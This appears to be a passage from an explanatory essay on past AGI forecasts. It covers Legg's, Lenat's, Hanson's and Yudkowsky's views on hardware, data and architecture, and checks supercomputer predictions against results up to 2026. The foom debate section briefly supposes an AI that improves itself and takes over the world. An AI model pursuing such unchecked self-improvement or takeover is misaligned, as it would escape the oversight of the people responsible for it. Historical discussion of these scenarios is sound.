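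Brooks used Deep Blue as an example of what speed alone can do. It worked in essentially the same way as the chess programs Kasparov had played in the late 1980s. It searched through moves and had no stage for strategic planning, but it searched so deeply that Kasparov said it played as though it had a plan. Brooks accepted that more computing power might do the same for models of intelligence, but he didn't think it would solve everything. He wrote that even a computer with the processing power of a brain would not play Go well by brute-force search.

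Brooks thought wrong settings were an unlikely explanation. Neural networks might work much better with five layers than with the usual three, or simulated evolution might need populations of 100,000 instead of a thousand. But if so, he reasoned, somebody would already have stumbled on the right combination. The gap in this argument is that bigger networks and populations take more computing power. If researchers' computers were too slow to try the right settings, nobody could have found them. Brooks treated wrong settings and slow computers as separate explanations, but he could rule out the first only by assuming that computers were fast enough.

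Brooks favored the fourth possibility, that models of living things were missing something basic. He compared them to a simulation of elastic balls written by programmers who didn't quite understand physics and left out mass. The balls would fall correctly, and the error would show only when they collided. Brooks thought the missing piece might be a new kind of mathematics, though not necessarily a strange one. A good mathematician of the late nineteenth century could have learned the idea of computation in a few days, but scientists who had never heard of it could not have explained a working computer.

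A year later, in *Beyond Computation*, Brooks (2002) compared his field to astronomy before calculus. Astronomers had observations and geometry but could not make really good predictions without calculus. He expected the missing principle to let computers recognize objects in general, among other things. In 2002, computers could track faces but could not pick out a pair of glasses on a table, which a three-year-old can do.

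### Calculators without arithmetic

*Artificial Addition* (Yudkowsky, 2007) uses a parable to explain how the field could be missing a basic idea while so many people had plans for building AI without it. In the parable, people can count and add sheep by instinct but don't know how they do it. Their calculators look up sums in a table that experts have filled in by hand, for numbers up to a hundred, so typing in "two hundred plus two hundred" returns an error. The best experts think it will take at least a century to build a calculator that adds as well as a twelve-year-old.

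People in this world propose many ways to build a machine that adds, but Yudkowsky objects that none of them is trying to find out what addition is. Some want to enter more facts, or build a machine that learns them by looking at apples or reading the web. Others want to evolve a calculator, copy the circuits of a brain, or train a neural network that adds in some way its makers don't understand. One person blames a lack of computing power and uses Moore's law to predict success between 4:00 and 4:30 in the morning on April 27, 2031.

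The numbers show why he chose arithmetic. A table of every sum of two numbers below 100 has 10,000 entries, while a table for numbers of up to ten digits has $10^{20}$. If computers double in capacity every year, going from the first table to the second takes 53 years, and the calculator still fails at eleven digits. The method children learn at school needs only the hundred sums of single digits and a rule for carrying, and it works for numbers of any length.

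Yudkowsky also gave an example from AI. If your burglar alarm goes off, there is probably a burglar, but if you then learn that there was a small earthquake nearby, there probably isn't. Researchers had invented dozens of special logics to handle such reasoning, in which new information can overturn a conclusion, and kept having to patch them. The computer scientist Judea Pearl solved the problem with graphical models, which combine ordinary probability with diagrams of how events depend on each other. Yudkowsky wrote that researchers without this insight could only keep adding patches.

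But the parable works partly because we already know that addition has a short, general method. Intelligence might be more like a vocabulary, which people have to learn a word at a time. Gathering facts would then be a large part of the job, not a way of avoiding it. Some of the plans he mocks would also work in principle. Evolution, a process with no understanding, had already produced people who could add in his imaginary world, and a good enough copy of their brains would add too. So he can show only that people are unlikely to succeed without insight, not that insight is the only possible route.

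One reader, commenting after the rise of deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers), thought the parable had aged badly in one respect, because researchers had made general-purpose networks much larger without learning much about the subjects they trained them on. The reader still gave Yudkowsky some credit, because researchers had first needed to find kinds of network that learned efficiently. Another reader asked who had seriously held the view in the Moore's law joke, and someone replied with the names of Moravec and Legg.

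### Legg's search for the right algorithms

In December 2009, while working with neuroscientists at University College London, Legg published a yearly review of his predictions, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009). He wrote that computing power was "unlikely to be the issue anymore" and that the main question was whether people could find the right algorithms. He expected supercomputers to keep improving for at least another decade. A personal computer with two good graphics cards could already do about $10^{13}$ operations per second when multiplying matrices, a tenth of Moravec's figure for the brain.

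Legg still thought that faster computers would help. They would let researchers run more and larger experiments in their search for algorithms, and also use less efficient algorithms. If the first method that works uses a thousand times as much computation as necessary, ten doublings of computer speed will make up for it. McCarthy thought that heavy computation showed a lack of understanding, but Legg was willing to start with an inefficient method.

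Legg thought that neuroscientists had already found part of the answer in the way the brain handles reward. In reinforcement learning, a program or an animal learns by trial and error which actions lead to rewards. One form of it, temporal difference learning, works by correcting predictions. The learner gives each situation $s$ a value $V(s)$, its estimate of the rewards still to come. When it receives a reward $r$ and moves to a new situation $s'$, it calculates the error

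$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is a number, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. If $\delta$ is positive, things have gone better than expected, and the learner raises its estimate for $s$. It can therefore learn at every step, without waiting for the final result.

According to Legg, the brain did essentially this, although the evidence suggested it used several variants at once. The brain also seemed to switch between planning with a model of the world and acting without one, and to reward itself for finding informative cues. He thought this was "a fairly sensible looking AGI design". Experts in the field told him they already had a good idea of how the system worked and would understand it within ten years.

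This mattered to Legg because many people had told him that reinforcement learning had nothing to do with AGI. The brain is a working example of general intelligence, so any fact about its methods helps narrow the search. He wrote that the range of designs known to contain a working one "contracts exponentially" as such hints accumulate. If each hint ruled out half of the remaining designs, ten hints would leave about one in a thousand.

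The cortex was a much harder problem. Legg doubted that neuroscientists studying it would be of much use to AGI researchers for at least five years. He recommended Hawkins's book to beginners as a fun read but found little in it that was original. He looked instead to machine learning, especially deep belief networks, which are neural networks built in layers, each learning to model the patterns in the layer below. He also mentioned temporal graphical models, which describe how probabilities change over time, and slow feature analysis, which finds slowly changing features in a fast-changing input such as video. He guessed that within ten years such work would produce models powerful enough to do the job of the cortex in an AGI.

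Legg had described what might happen next in a talk in London that Halloween. Wood (2009) reported in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s* that Legg assumed desktop computers would reach $10^{15}$ operations per second by the early 2020s, and that researchers would have powerful algorithms for deep belief networks and a fairly good understanding of reward learning in the brain. Many groups would then be working on brain-like designs. The most promising groups would get time on supercomputers a thousand times as fast as their desktops, and a program almost at human level might suddenly go far beyond it. Legg expected nobody would have a practical theory of how to make such a machine safe by then.

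Part of his evidence was MC-AIXI, a program that had learned tic-tac-toe, simple mazes and a simple version of Pac-Man without being told how to play any of them well. These are small problems, and one reader of Wood's report suggested that human-level intelligence might take ten thousand of the supercomputers Legg had in mind.

Legg expected AGI in the 2020s, and readers of his December post questioned his confidence. One of them, Carl Shulman, pointed out that other people with similar knowledge disagreed, including the MIT cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum. Legg replied that cognitive science usually seemed speculative to him, "almost like philosophy". Another reader had read a fair number of neuroscience papers and found nothing distinctly relevant to AGI. Legg knew very few people who followed both fields, and although they mostly agreed with him, he admitted they were probably a biased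 sample. The experts' confidence also applied only to reward learning. Legg had only his own guess about the cortex, which he thought was the hardest part.

### Software that doesn't improve like chips

In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) disagreed that progress in hardware would bring progress in software. He wrote that the "Great Shame" of computer science was that people were not getting much better at writing software as computers got much faster. He thought there was even a "reverse Moore's Law", because programs became slower and more bloated until they used up the new machines' added capacity. He admitted that this was a little unfair, since speech recognition and translation had improved.

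Lanier's example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop. Ten years earlier it had taken about an hour, but on his new, much faster laptop he had to leave it running overnight. One reason is that the work often grows faster than the data. If a program's running time depends on the square of the amount of data, a hundred times as much data takes 10,000 times as many steps, so a computer a hundred times as fast takes a hundred times as long to finish. Another reason is that parts of a computer improve at different rates. The capacity of Lanier's disks had grown faster than the speed of the connections that carried data to and from them.

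He put much of the blame on what he called brittleness. Software "breaks before it bends", so a small mismatch between two pieces of code can stop both. As programs grow, they accumulate old code that programmers can't easily replace, and each new piece has to fit with it.

Some of Lanier's colleagues hoped to escape this by running a neural network that would eventually become large and fast enough to have an insight and rewrite its own operating system. Lanier replied that in every known example, things that can change quickly can't change very much. Germs, for example, adapt quickly to new drugs but would take a very long time to evolve into owls. He saw no evidence that Moore's law could overcome these problems without unforeseeable intellectual achievements. In a postscript later that month, he denied that the pace of such achievements was inevitably increasing. If hardware kept improving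 and software stayed mediocre, he expected "a planet of helpdesks", where almost everyone worked on keeping the computers running.

Most of his evidence came from operating systems, office programs and other software written by hand. The same problems may not apply to a learning program, whose code can stay short while the network and its data grow.

Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, defended the progress of software, but his figures support much of Lanier's complaint. He estimated that programmers' productivity doubles every six years and that the price-performance of computers doubles every year. At those rates, over 24 years programmers become 16 times as productive, while computers become about 17 million times as fast for the money.

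Kurzweil could accept this gap because he planned to copy the processes by which a brain organizes itself, and didn't expect anyone to program a mind by hand. His answer to Lanier therefore depended on how soon people would understand those processes.

### An age of failed dreams

The science-fiction writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge had done much to popularize the idea of the Singularity, and he still thought it the most likely future barring a catastrophe. But in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, a talk on long-term thinking, Vinge (2007) asked what could prevent it. His most plausible explanation was that people would never learn how to "do the software".

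Vinge expected that such a failure would eventually stop hardware progress as well. Companies would start huge projects to use the new computing power, and the projects would fail so badly that no amount of money could hide it. A bug in a fully automatic air traffic system, for example, might send a dozen aircraft to the same place at once. Customers would then lose interest in faster chips that nobody could use properly, and manufacturers would slow their plans to improve them. Moore's law would end before chipmakers reached any obvious physical limit. Data storage would be among the last technologies to stop improving, because its structure is simple and regular.

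Vinge called this period the "Age of Failed Dreams". He imagined elderly nerds in 2040 wandering their retirement homes and asking where the Singularity was. He didn't expect this, though. In notes for a later talk, Vinge (2010) stood by his 1993 statement that he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030.

### The complexity brake

The Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves were similarly pessimistic about the science of the mind. In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), they thought that Kurzweil's schedule required brain research to speed up massively. They expected it to slow down instead, because of what they called the complexity brake. Allen and Greaves wrote that as scientists learn more about a natural system, they usually need more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories to make further progress.

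A simple model shows how strong this brake could be. Suppose each step in understanding the brain takes twice as much work as the last, and the amount of research doubles every ten years. Scientists then take about one step per decade, so even exponential growth in research produces only steady progress. If better tools kept the work per step constant, the number of steps per decade would double every ten years. Allen and Greaves expected something closer to steady progress, and Kurzweil something closer to exponential progress.

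According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, Allen and Greaves argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. They thought people could get the software by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating brains, or creating something equivalent from scratch, but that none of these was likely to succeed by 2045. They compared duplicating a brain to simulating a bird in flight, an analogy that Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* also reported. A complete diagram of the bird's anatomy isn't enough for the simulation, because the programmer also has to know how the parts work together.

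In *Kurzweil Responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen appeared not to have read *The Singularity Is Near*, which already answered critics who thought software was falling behind. He also attacked Allen and Greaves's claim that evolution had shaped every structure in the brain for a particular job, unlike a computer with its billions of identical transistors. Kurzweil repeated his argument that the genome is too small to hold a separate design for each structure.

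This is a good argument against the claim that every structure is unique, but it doesn't give a date. The size of the genome limits how much there is to discover about the brain's initial design, but it doesn't limit how long the discovery will take, because even a short program can be very hard to work out from its behavior. AI Impacts traces the disagreement to how fast people's understanding of intelligence was growing.

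### What each view predicts

If AI lacked a basic theory, faster computers running known methods would keep failing at the same tasks. Brooks named general object recognition as one such task, and both he and McCarthy named Go. The failures would end when somebody found the missing idea, and researchers could then explain why the new programs worked. If McCarthy was also right about hardware, those programs could run on a computer from the 1970s.

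If Legg was right, computers would be ready before the algorithms. Deep networks and reinforcement learning would supply the main parts of an AGI, and the networks would be able to do the cortex's job by about 2020, whether or not anyone understood the cortex. The first successful methods might be very wasteful, which would favor groups with large computers. A system that worked well but that its builders could not explain would fit Legg's account and be evidence against Yudkowsky's.

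The pessimists' predictions are easier to tell apart from Legg's. If Lanier was right, software would get slower and more fragile as it grew, and it would need more and more people to maintain it. Allen and Greaves predicted that brain research would become harder as it advanced and that nobody would build human-level AI by 2045. In Vinge's scenario, companies would abandon their most ambitious automation projects, and chipmakers would slow down because too few customers had a use for faster chips.

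## The cases for data and for architecture

Legg was looking for learning methods good enough to let a program pick up its own knowledge. Douglas Lenat, an American computer scientist, came to think that a program has to know a great deal before it can learn much. Around 1980 he had built EURISKO, a well-known learning program that made up rules of thumb and revised them as it ran. It won tournaments with unconventional tactics, but programs of this kind made their best discoveries early and then made little further progress.

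Hanson, who had questioned Moravec about hardware in 1998, found Lenat's explanation plausible and defended it in a 2008 blog debate with Yudkowsky, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson took EURISKO to show that "architecture is overrated" and that AIs learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. If so, faster computers and better learning rules would not help much until somebody supplied the knowledge.

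### Common sense by hand

Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 at MCC, a research company in Austin, Texas. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) begins with the drawbacks of expert systems, programs that answered questions in one specialty by following rules gathered from human experts. These programs were brittle, meaning they failed on problems their builders hadn't foreseen, and they took a lot of labor to build.

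Lenat and colleagues thought common sense would help with both problems. A medical program might contain facts about hundreds of diseases but not the fact that the dead need no medicine. With enough everyday knowledge, it could use that knowledge when its specialized rules did not cover a case. It could also use analogy, so that a person adding a new subject could start from a similar one already in the system. They planned to spend about a decade building one large store of facts, rules of thumb and methods for reasoning with them.

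Cyc's staff typed in this knowledge as separate assertions. *The Cyc Knowledge Base* explains that Cyc divides them into hundreds of "microtheories", groups of assertions that share the same assumptions. One microtheory can include the assertion that vampires fear garlic and another the assertion that there are no vampires, and Cyc can use both without contradiction.

By 1995 the Cyc project had taken 100 person-years of work. In the progress report *CYC*, Lenat (1995) counted about 100,000 concepts and a million handmade assertions. That is 10,000 assertions per person per year, or about 40 per working day.

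Lenat didn't intend to type in everything. People would enter knowledge only until the system knew enough to ask good questions, read, and learn for itself. A small model shows what this plan depends on. Suppose people add $h$ assertions a year, and the system adds a fraction $a$ of what it already knows. Its knowledge $K$ then grows at the rate

$$\frac{dK}{dt} = h + aK.$$

Once $K$ passes $h/a$, the system learns more assertions each year than its staff enter. Let $h$ be 100,000 assertions a year, close to Cyc's average over its first eleven years. If $a$ is 10 percent a year, the system overtakes its staff at a million assertions, after about seven years. If $a$ is 1 percent, it needs ten million assertions and 69 years. The outcome therefore depends mostly on $a$, which can't be found by counting assertions. Cyc had also inferred and stored millions of further statements by 1995, but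 these only followed from what people had already entered.

In a 1993 passage that Hanson quoted, Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha called content "the bottleneck or chokepoint" for AI, and joked that the initials of architecture, implementation and representation spell AIR. Lenat hadn't changed his mind by 2016, when MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* reported his view that machine learning would be flawed without some hand-coded knowledge.

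### A billion words of examples

Other researchers agreed that programs were short of knowledge but thought that ordinary text already contained it. Banko and Brill (2001) pointed out in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* that hundreds of billions of words were available online. Yet researchers still developed and compared their algorithms for most basic language tasks on collections of a million words or less.

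Michele Banko and Eric Brill, who worked at Microsoft, trained several learning methods to pick the right word from a set that people often confuse, such as "then" and "than". Most published text already uses the right word, so a program can hide the word, guess it, and check the answer without anyone labeling examples. Accuracy kept improving as they increased the training text to about a billion words.

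A larger collection of text would help because it contains more examples of rare phrases. Suppose a telling phrase appears once in every ten million words. A million-word collection will probably not contain it, while a billion-word collection will have about a hundred examples. Even a clever algorithm can't recover a phrase that isn't in the text. So comparing algorithms on a million words may not show which would do best on a billion, and researchers may work for years on refinements that help less than more text would.

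Data Skeptic's podcast page *Very Large Corpora and Zipf's Law* credits Banko and Brill's experiment with popularizing the idea that more examples alone could improve results on many language tasks. The experiment covered only one task, and Banko and Brill noted that they were fortunate to have free labels for it. Other tasks would require paying for labels or finding a way to do without them.

Eight years later, three Google researchers, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009), turned the idea into a general argument in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*. They argued that problems involving human behavior, such as understanding language, had not been solved with neat formulas like $F = ma$. They noted that an informal grammar of English runs to more than 1,700 pages and is still incomplete. In his announcement of the essay, Pereira (2009) urged researchers to stop acting as if they were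 trying to write "extremely elegant theories" and to use the data they had instead.

By then, Google had collected a trillion words from unfiltered web pages. The text was full of spelling mistakes and broken sentences, and it lacked the careful grammatical labels of the Brown Corpus, a standard collection of a million words. But it was a million times as large. The three thought it could provide a complete model for some tasks, if only they knew how to extract it.

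That condition makes the argument partly about algorithms. The essay advised using methods that can learn from unlabeled data, which is far more plentiful than labeled data, and letting the model keep the detail in the data instead of reducing it to a few parameters. Researchers still had to invent methods that did this well. In effect, the essay was advising them to look for methods that improve with more data, which is compatible with much of what Legg hoped for.

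The essay is much harder to reconcile with Cyc. It also rejected the semantic web, a plan for people to label web pages with their meanings in a form computers could use, because the labeling would cost too much. If every ten words of Google's trillion contained one fact worth entering, entering them by hand at Cyc's pace of 10,000 per person per year would take ten million person-years. Most of those facts would be repeats, but even if 99.9 percent were, the rest would still take 10,000 person-years.

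Halevy and his colleagues were writing about language tasks and did not forecast AGI. But where Lenat thought a machine needed common sense before it could read, they suggested that it could get much of what it needed from text it didn't yet understand.

### The right parts in the right design

Goertzel thought the field already had many of the parts of a mind but had not joined them in a design where they could help each other. *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, a survey in the book he edited with Pennachin, explains the shortcomings of older designs. Soar treated thinking as problem-solving by a collection of rules of thumb. The survey called it "by no means a total failure", but also a disembodied tool without real autonomy or self-understanding. ACT-R, which made some use of probability, was closer to what AGI researchers wanted.

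Goertzel's own designs were Novamente and then OpenCog, an open-source project that began in 2008. Both kept knowledge in a shared network on which several processes worked at once. One process inferred uncertain conclusions from this knowledge, another produced small programs through a kind of simulated evolution, and another selected which items to prioritize. If logical inference had too many possibilities to search, the evolutionary process might help by finding a pattern that narrowed them down. Neither system has become an AGI.

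Goertzel called this mutual help "cognitive synergy" and used it to explain why AGI researchers had so few results to show. In *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) noted that human-level AGI had obvious candidates for a final test, such as the Turing test, but that no good test existed for a partly complete system. They suggested that synergy was the reason, since a design whose parts depend on each other may do little until nearly all of them work.

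As an extreme case, suppose a mind has ten parts, and its overall ability is the product of how well each part works. If every part works half as well as it should, the mind has $0.5^{10}$, or about a thousandth, of its full ability. Raising every part to 90 percent brings the mind to about 35 percent. A sponsor who visited when the parts were at 50 percent would see almost no ability, even though the builders were making good progress.

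The sponsor would see the same thing if the design were hopeless. Goertzel and Wigmore's explanation may be right, but accepting it removes the main evidence an outsider could use to tell a good unfinished design from a bad one.

Pei Wang, who had also helped to found the AGI field, wanted a single principle instead of a collection of parts. He defined intelligence as the ability to adapt when knowledge and resources, including time to think, are insufficient. His Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, or NARS, used one logic for learning, planning and all other thinking, and all its beliefs remained open to revision.

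Each belief in NARS has two numbers. If the system has $w$ pieces of evidence about a statement and $w^+$ of them support it, then in the usual version

$$\text{frequency} = \frac{w^+}{w}, \qquad \text{confidence} = \frac{w}{w+1}.$$

After seeing ten ravens, nine of them black, the system assigns the statement "ravens are black" a frequency of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.91. After a hundred ravens, ninety of them black, the frequency is still 0.9 but the confidence is 0.99. Confidence never reaches 1, so the system can always revise its estimate when it gets new evidence. When a system like this performs badly, Wang would look for a fault in the logic or a lack of experience, while Goertzel would suspect a missing part.

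Yudkowsky was firmly on the side of many parts in 2002. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, a chapter for Goertzel and Pennachin's book, described a mind as a system of specialized parts that need each other. A person without a heart, he pointed out, is not a slightly less efficient person. He blamed AI's failures on "physics envy", the hope that one simple process would explain all of intelligence, whether that process was logic, parallel computing or something else. (Halevy and his colleagues later borrowed the same phrase from economics, but their cure for it was more data.)

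His own design had five levels, which from bottom to top were code, the senses, concepts, thoughts (which combine concepts) and deliberation (which strings thoughts together). He accused earlier researchers of leaving out the senses because they assumed a mind didn't need them, without first finding out what the senses did for thinking.

Yudkowsky thought physics envy also did practical harm. Researchers kept reusing methods like search trees and neural networks because a programmer could set one up without building the rest of a mind around it. They had largely ignored the ideas in EURISKO, which he thought were very good, and even Lenat apparently didn't reuse them in Cyc.

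Each part of the brain had to be useful as soon as it evolved, so our ancestors had many complicated abilities before they had general intelligence. Yudkowsky thought that human designers could instead plan all the parts together. The result might be a complete but "imbecilic mind" that could then help improve itself. He therefore expected crude general intelligence to appear early in a successful project and become more capable afterward.

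### Twenty-one people at AGI-09

In March 2009, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 people at the second AGI conference, in Washington, DC. They published a summary in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010) and then the results in *How long until human-level AI?* (2011). Eleven respondents were academics, including six PhD students, and most of the others worked at companies or independent research organizations. All but four of the 21 said they were doing AI research.

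AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* gives median dates for a machine passing the Turing test: 2020 for a 10 percent chance, 2040 for 50 percent and 2075 for 90 percent. The participants disagreed about whether this would happen before or after a machine could match a third-grade pupil or do science worthy of a Nobel Prize. One thought Nobel-level science would be easier, because a machine taking the Turing test also has to fake human weaknesses.

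The survey asked how an extra $100 billion a year would change these dates, and participants moved their estimates by only a few years. (Because of a typo, some participants saw $1 billion instead.) Many said that AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few dedicated people. Several thought so much money would slow the field down by turning scholars into administrators or by putting everything into one approach, as Japan had done with its Fifth Generation computer project. They preferred modest grants for many groups. Goertzel and colleagues thought these doubts were sincere because the people who expressed them would have gained most from the money.

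A strong majority thought the first AGI would come from an integrative design, one that combined several approaches. The alternatives included neural networks, probability theory, evolutionary learning and a large hand-coded knowledge base like Cyc. None of these got strong support from more than a few people, though probability theory did best.

This is good evidence of what AGI researchers believed, but it does little to show that they were right. AI Impacts notes that people who attend an AGI conference are probably unusually optimistic about its timing. They were probably also unusually likely to favor integrative designs, since Ben Goertzel, a leading figure in the field, had spent years promoting one. In a 2006 poll of academic AI researchers, most of whom didn't work on AGI, 41 percent thought computers would take more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence,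 and another 41 percent said they never would.

### Content or insight?

In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether a single AI project could shoot ahead of the rest of the world within weeks, a scenario they called "foom". Toward the end, Hanson decided that the disagreement came down to how powerful architecture is in AI and how quickly people could find new insights into it. He used "content" for the many small, separable features of a system and "architecture" for the few important ones that everything else depends on.

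Hanson began his case for content with innovation in general, where most of the value comes from many small improvements. In 1968, Douglas Engelbart's team demonstrated the computer mouse, video conferencing and a working form of hypertext. These were great insights, but they did not make the team extraordinarily productive, because good tools also need thousands of minor improvements from a large community of users. Hanson later compared minds to cities, which work well because people have got many details right. He noted that nobody expects a genius to discover the theory of cities and use it to build one that makes New York obsolete.

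He then claimed that AI's record looked the same. He had seen endless rearrangements of a few old architectural ideas, in systems that contained almost no knowledge. Academics had little reason to fix this, because it is hard to publish a paper about adding facts to somebody else's large project. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, a 2011 post, he added that most successes in AI came when hardware got cheap enough to run old methods with more computation. He said many recent successes also combined many different small contributions. His examples were Watson, the IBM program that had just won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and Norvig's argument for data.

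Yudkowsky rejected Hanson's idea of knowledge. Like Moravec, he thought that most thinking is unconscious. People notice only the sentences it produces, so AI researchers had written down the sentences and left out the machinery that gives them meaning. You can train a chimpanzee, whose brain is far more sophisticated than Cyc, to hold up signs for "Paris", "is the capital of" and "France", but you can't explain to it that Paris is the capital of France.

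Yudkowsky proposed a test: replace every English name in a program with a random string of letters and see what the program can still do. Deep Blue would still win at chess. In Cyc, "Paris is the capital of France" might become "G12 stands in relation G7 to G3", and he thought almost nothing would remain except a little counting and logic. Hanson replied that replacing every word a person heard would ruin their ability to hold a conversation too, and that conversation is a useful skill.

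Both have a point. Cyc would draw the same conclusions after the change, so the test shows how much of its apparent understanding comes from the person reading the English. But a textbook also depends on its reader, and it is still worth having if some other system can use it. Hanson saw Cyc partly as a resource for later AIs.

Yudkowsky and Hanson next disagreed about why humans had done so much better than chimpanzees. Yudkowsky pointed out that a chimpanzee's brain has a quarter of the volume of a human's, but four chimpanzees together can't do what one person can. He argued that a fairly small change in the brain's design had made an enormous difference, so there might be other such changes to find. Hanson argued that the gap came from culture. Language let people accumulate what others had learned, and culture brings only minor benefits until a species has enough of it to pass a threshold.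 Since only one species has advanced this far, we can't tell from the comparison whether the crucial change was in how brains work or in how much individuals could pass on to others.

Yudkowsky also thought that human reasoning has so many visible flaws that a mind without them would be well past the human level. Hanson answered that he could see that a car's bumper was too heavy without knowing how to build a car.

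### Twenty insights

Hanson tried to put a number on how much insight foom would take. If each of twenty deep insights made a system twice as effective, together they would make it

$$2^{20} \approx 1{,}000{,}000$$

times as effective. He said this was nowhere near enough, because an AI that began as something unimportant would have to grow by more than twenty factors of ten to take over the world. That would take at least 66 doublings, and Hanson saw no evidence that there were so many powerful insights to find.

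Yudkowsky replied that twenty factors of ten in a week did not sound right. He imagined several years of work to bring an AI to a critical point, then an improvement of two to six factors of ten before it could develop advanced nanotechnology, and further growth after that. He and Hanson had been arguing about how many insights there were without agreeing on how many the scenario needed. On Yudkowsky's figures, Hanson's twenty insights would be enough for six factors of ten, and seven would be enough for two.

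They came closest to agreement when Yudkowsky asked whether a human baby gets "raw data". Hanson said it did, but that its genes also told it what kinds of pattern to look for, and he counted this as content. Yudkowsky's picture was much the same with less built in, but he counted knowing how to look for causes as architecture. A learning system with a few good built-in assumptions and a vast amount of text could therefore give each of them something to claim. (They argued about this again in 2017, over AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go without studying human games.)

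Their expectations about how people would build AI are easier to compare. Hanson thought AI would need a great deal of content, and that getting human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into "the right math-inspired architecture is pure fantasy". He expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge if knowing a lot was nearly as important as Lenat thought. He also thought machines that could use Cyc should be feasible well before machines that could use ordinary human writing. He expected AI developers to share content and standards, so the whole industry might grow very quickly without any one project getting far ahead.

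A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later forum post, took Hanson's praise of Cyc to mean that each mental skill would need its own custom engineering. That reading seems a little too strong, since by 2011 Hanson expected future AIs to get their abilities from "vast mental content and computational resources".

Yudkowsky expected a well-designed mind to need less data and computation than a human. He thought a few programmers could teach it at first, and that it could later learn from the huge supply of electronic text. Eventually it would be able to improve its own design, and its abilities would then increase sharply within perhaps a week, or at most a couple of years.

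In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, a post from the debate, he returned to several of the plans he had mocked in his parable about addition. He granted that copying the brain or rerunning evolution would work eventually, but did not say the same of entering huge numbers of facts or running the best available neural networks on a supercomputer as fast as a brain. When asked whether he was using neural networks himself, he answered, "I think emphatically not."

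Yet a few days later he wrote that the default outcome was a dangerous AI built by researchers with only shallow insights. This AI would improve itself haphazardly until it was intelligent enough to do so properly.

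## Did the hardware arrive on time, and was it enough?

Most forecasts about supercomputers came true or nearly did, but those about cheap computers had mixed results. Moravec's forecast of a $1,000 computer with the brain's computing power came true about five years early, if a graphics card counts, while Kurzweil's fell short by a factor of about 35 in its target year.

| Forecast, in operations per second | What happened | Mark |
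| --- | --- | --- |
| Bostrom: top supercomputer at $10^{14}$ between 2004 and 2008 | $2.6 \times 10^{14}$ by October 2005 | Right |
| Bostrom: top supercomputer at $10^{17}$ between 2015 and 2024 | Between 2017 and 2020 | Right |
| Kurzweil: top supercomputer at $10^{16}$ around 2010 | 2011, with Japan's K computer | Right |
| Legg: top supercomputer at $10^{18}$ by 2020 | $4.4 \times 10^{17}$ in 2020, $1.1 \times 10^{18}$ in 2022 | Close |
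| Legg: top supercomputer at $10^{20}$ before 2030 | $2.2 \times 10^{18}$ in November 2026 | Probably wrong |
| Moravec: $10^{14}$ for $1,000 before 2030 | 2025, in 32-bit arithmetic | Right, with a doubt about units |
| Kurzweil: personal computer at $10^{16}$ by 2025 | About $3 \times 10^{14}$, in 8-bit arithmetic | Wrong |

### The fastest supercomputers

Legg's forecasts are the easiest to check because he named the test, LINPACK. It measures how fast a computer solves a large set of linear equations in high-precision (64-bit) arithmetic, and the TOP500 project has used it to rank supercomputers since 1993. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg predicted a top score of about $10^{18}$ FLOP/s by 2020. His graph placed the first such machine at 2019 because IBM was already discussing how to build it.

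The fastest supercomputer in late 2020 was Japan's Fugaku, at $4.42 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP/s according to TOP500's *November 2020* (2020). Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, was the first to pass $10^{18}$, with a score of $1.102 \times 10^{18}$ in TOP500's *June 2022* (2022). It was about eighteen months late, a small error given that Legg expected speeds to grow several hundredfold in ten years.

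He would have been right on a newer benchmark that lets the computer do much of the work in lower precision. Fugaku reached $2 \times 10^{18}$ on that test in 2020. TOP500's *Highlights* (2022) reports that Frontier scored $6.86 \times 10^{18}$ on it, compared with $1.1 \times 10^{18}$ at higher precision.

Legg also expected $10^{20}$ before 2030, even if progress slowed a bit after 2020. China's LineShine took first place in TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) with $2.198 \times 10^{18}$, and Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) gives the same score for November. The top score has grown only fivefold in six years. At that pace it would reach $10^{20}$ around 2041.

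But the list has stopped being a good guide to the computers that AI developers use. The November 2026 edition had only 27 new systems, the fewest ever, and Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, connects this with the amount of new hardware going to AI data centers. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a set of charts from a research group that tracks the field, puts the largest known AI data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100 chips. The H100 is an AI chip from Nvidia, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives its speed as $1.979 \times 10^{15}$ operations per second on 8-bit numbers. The whole site can therefore do

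$$1.5 \times 10^6 \times 1.979 \times 10^{15} \approx 3 \times 10^{21}$$

operations per second, thirty times Legg's figure for 2030. This can't rescue a forecast about LINPACK. It is a maximum from a specification sheet, for numbers with only 256 possible values, and it adds up chips that may never work on one problem together. Still, AI developers ended up with more arithmetic than Legg had forecast, in a rough form that suits neural networks.

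### What $1,000 bought

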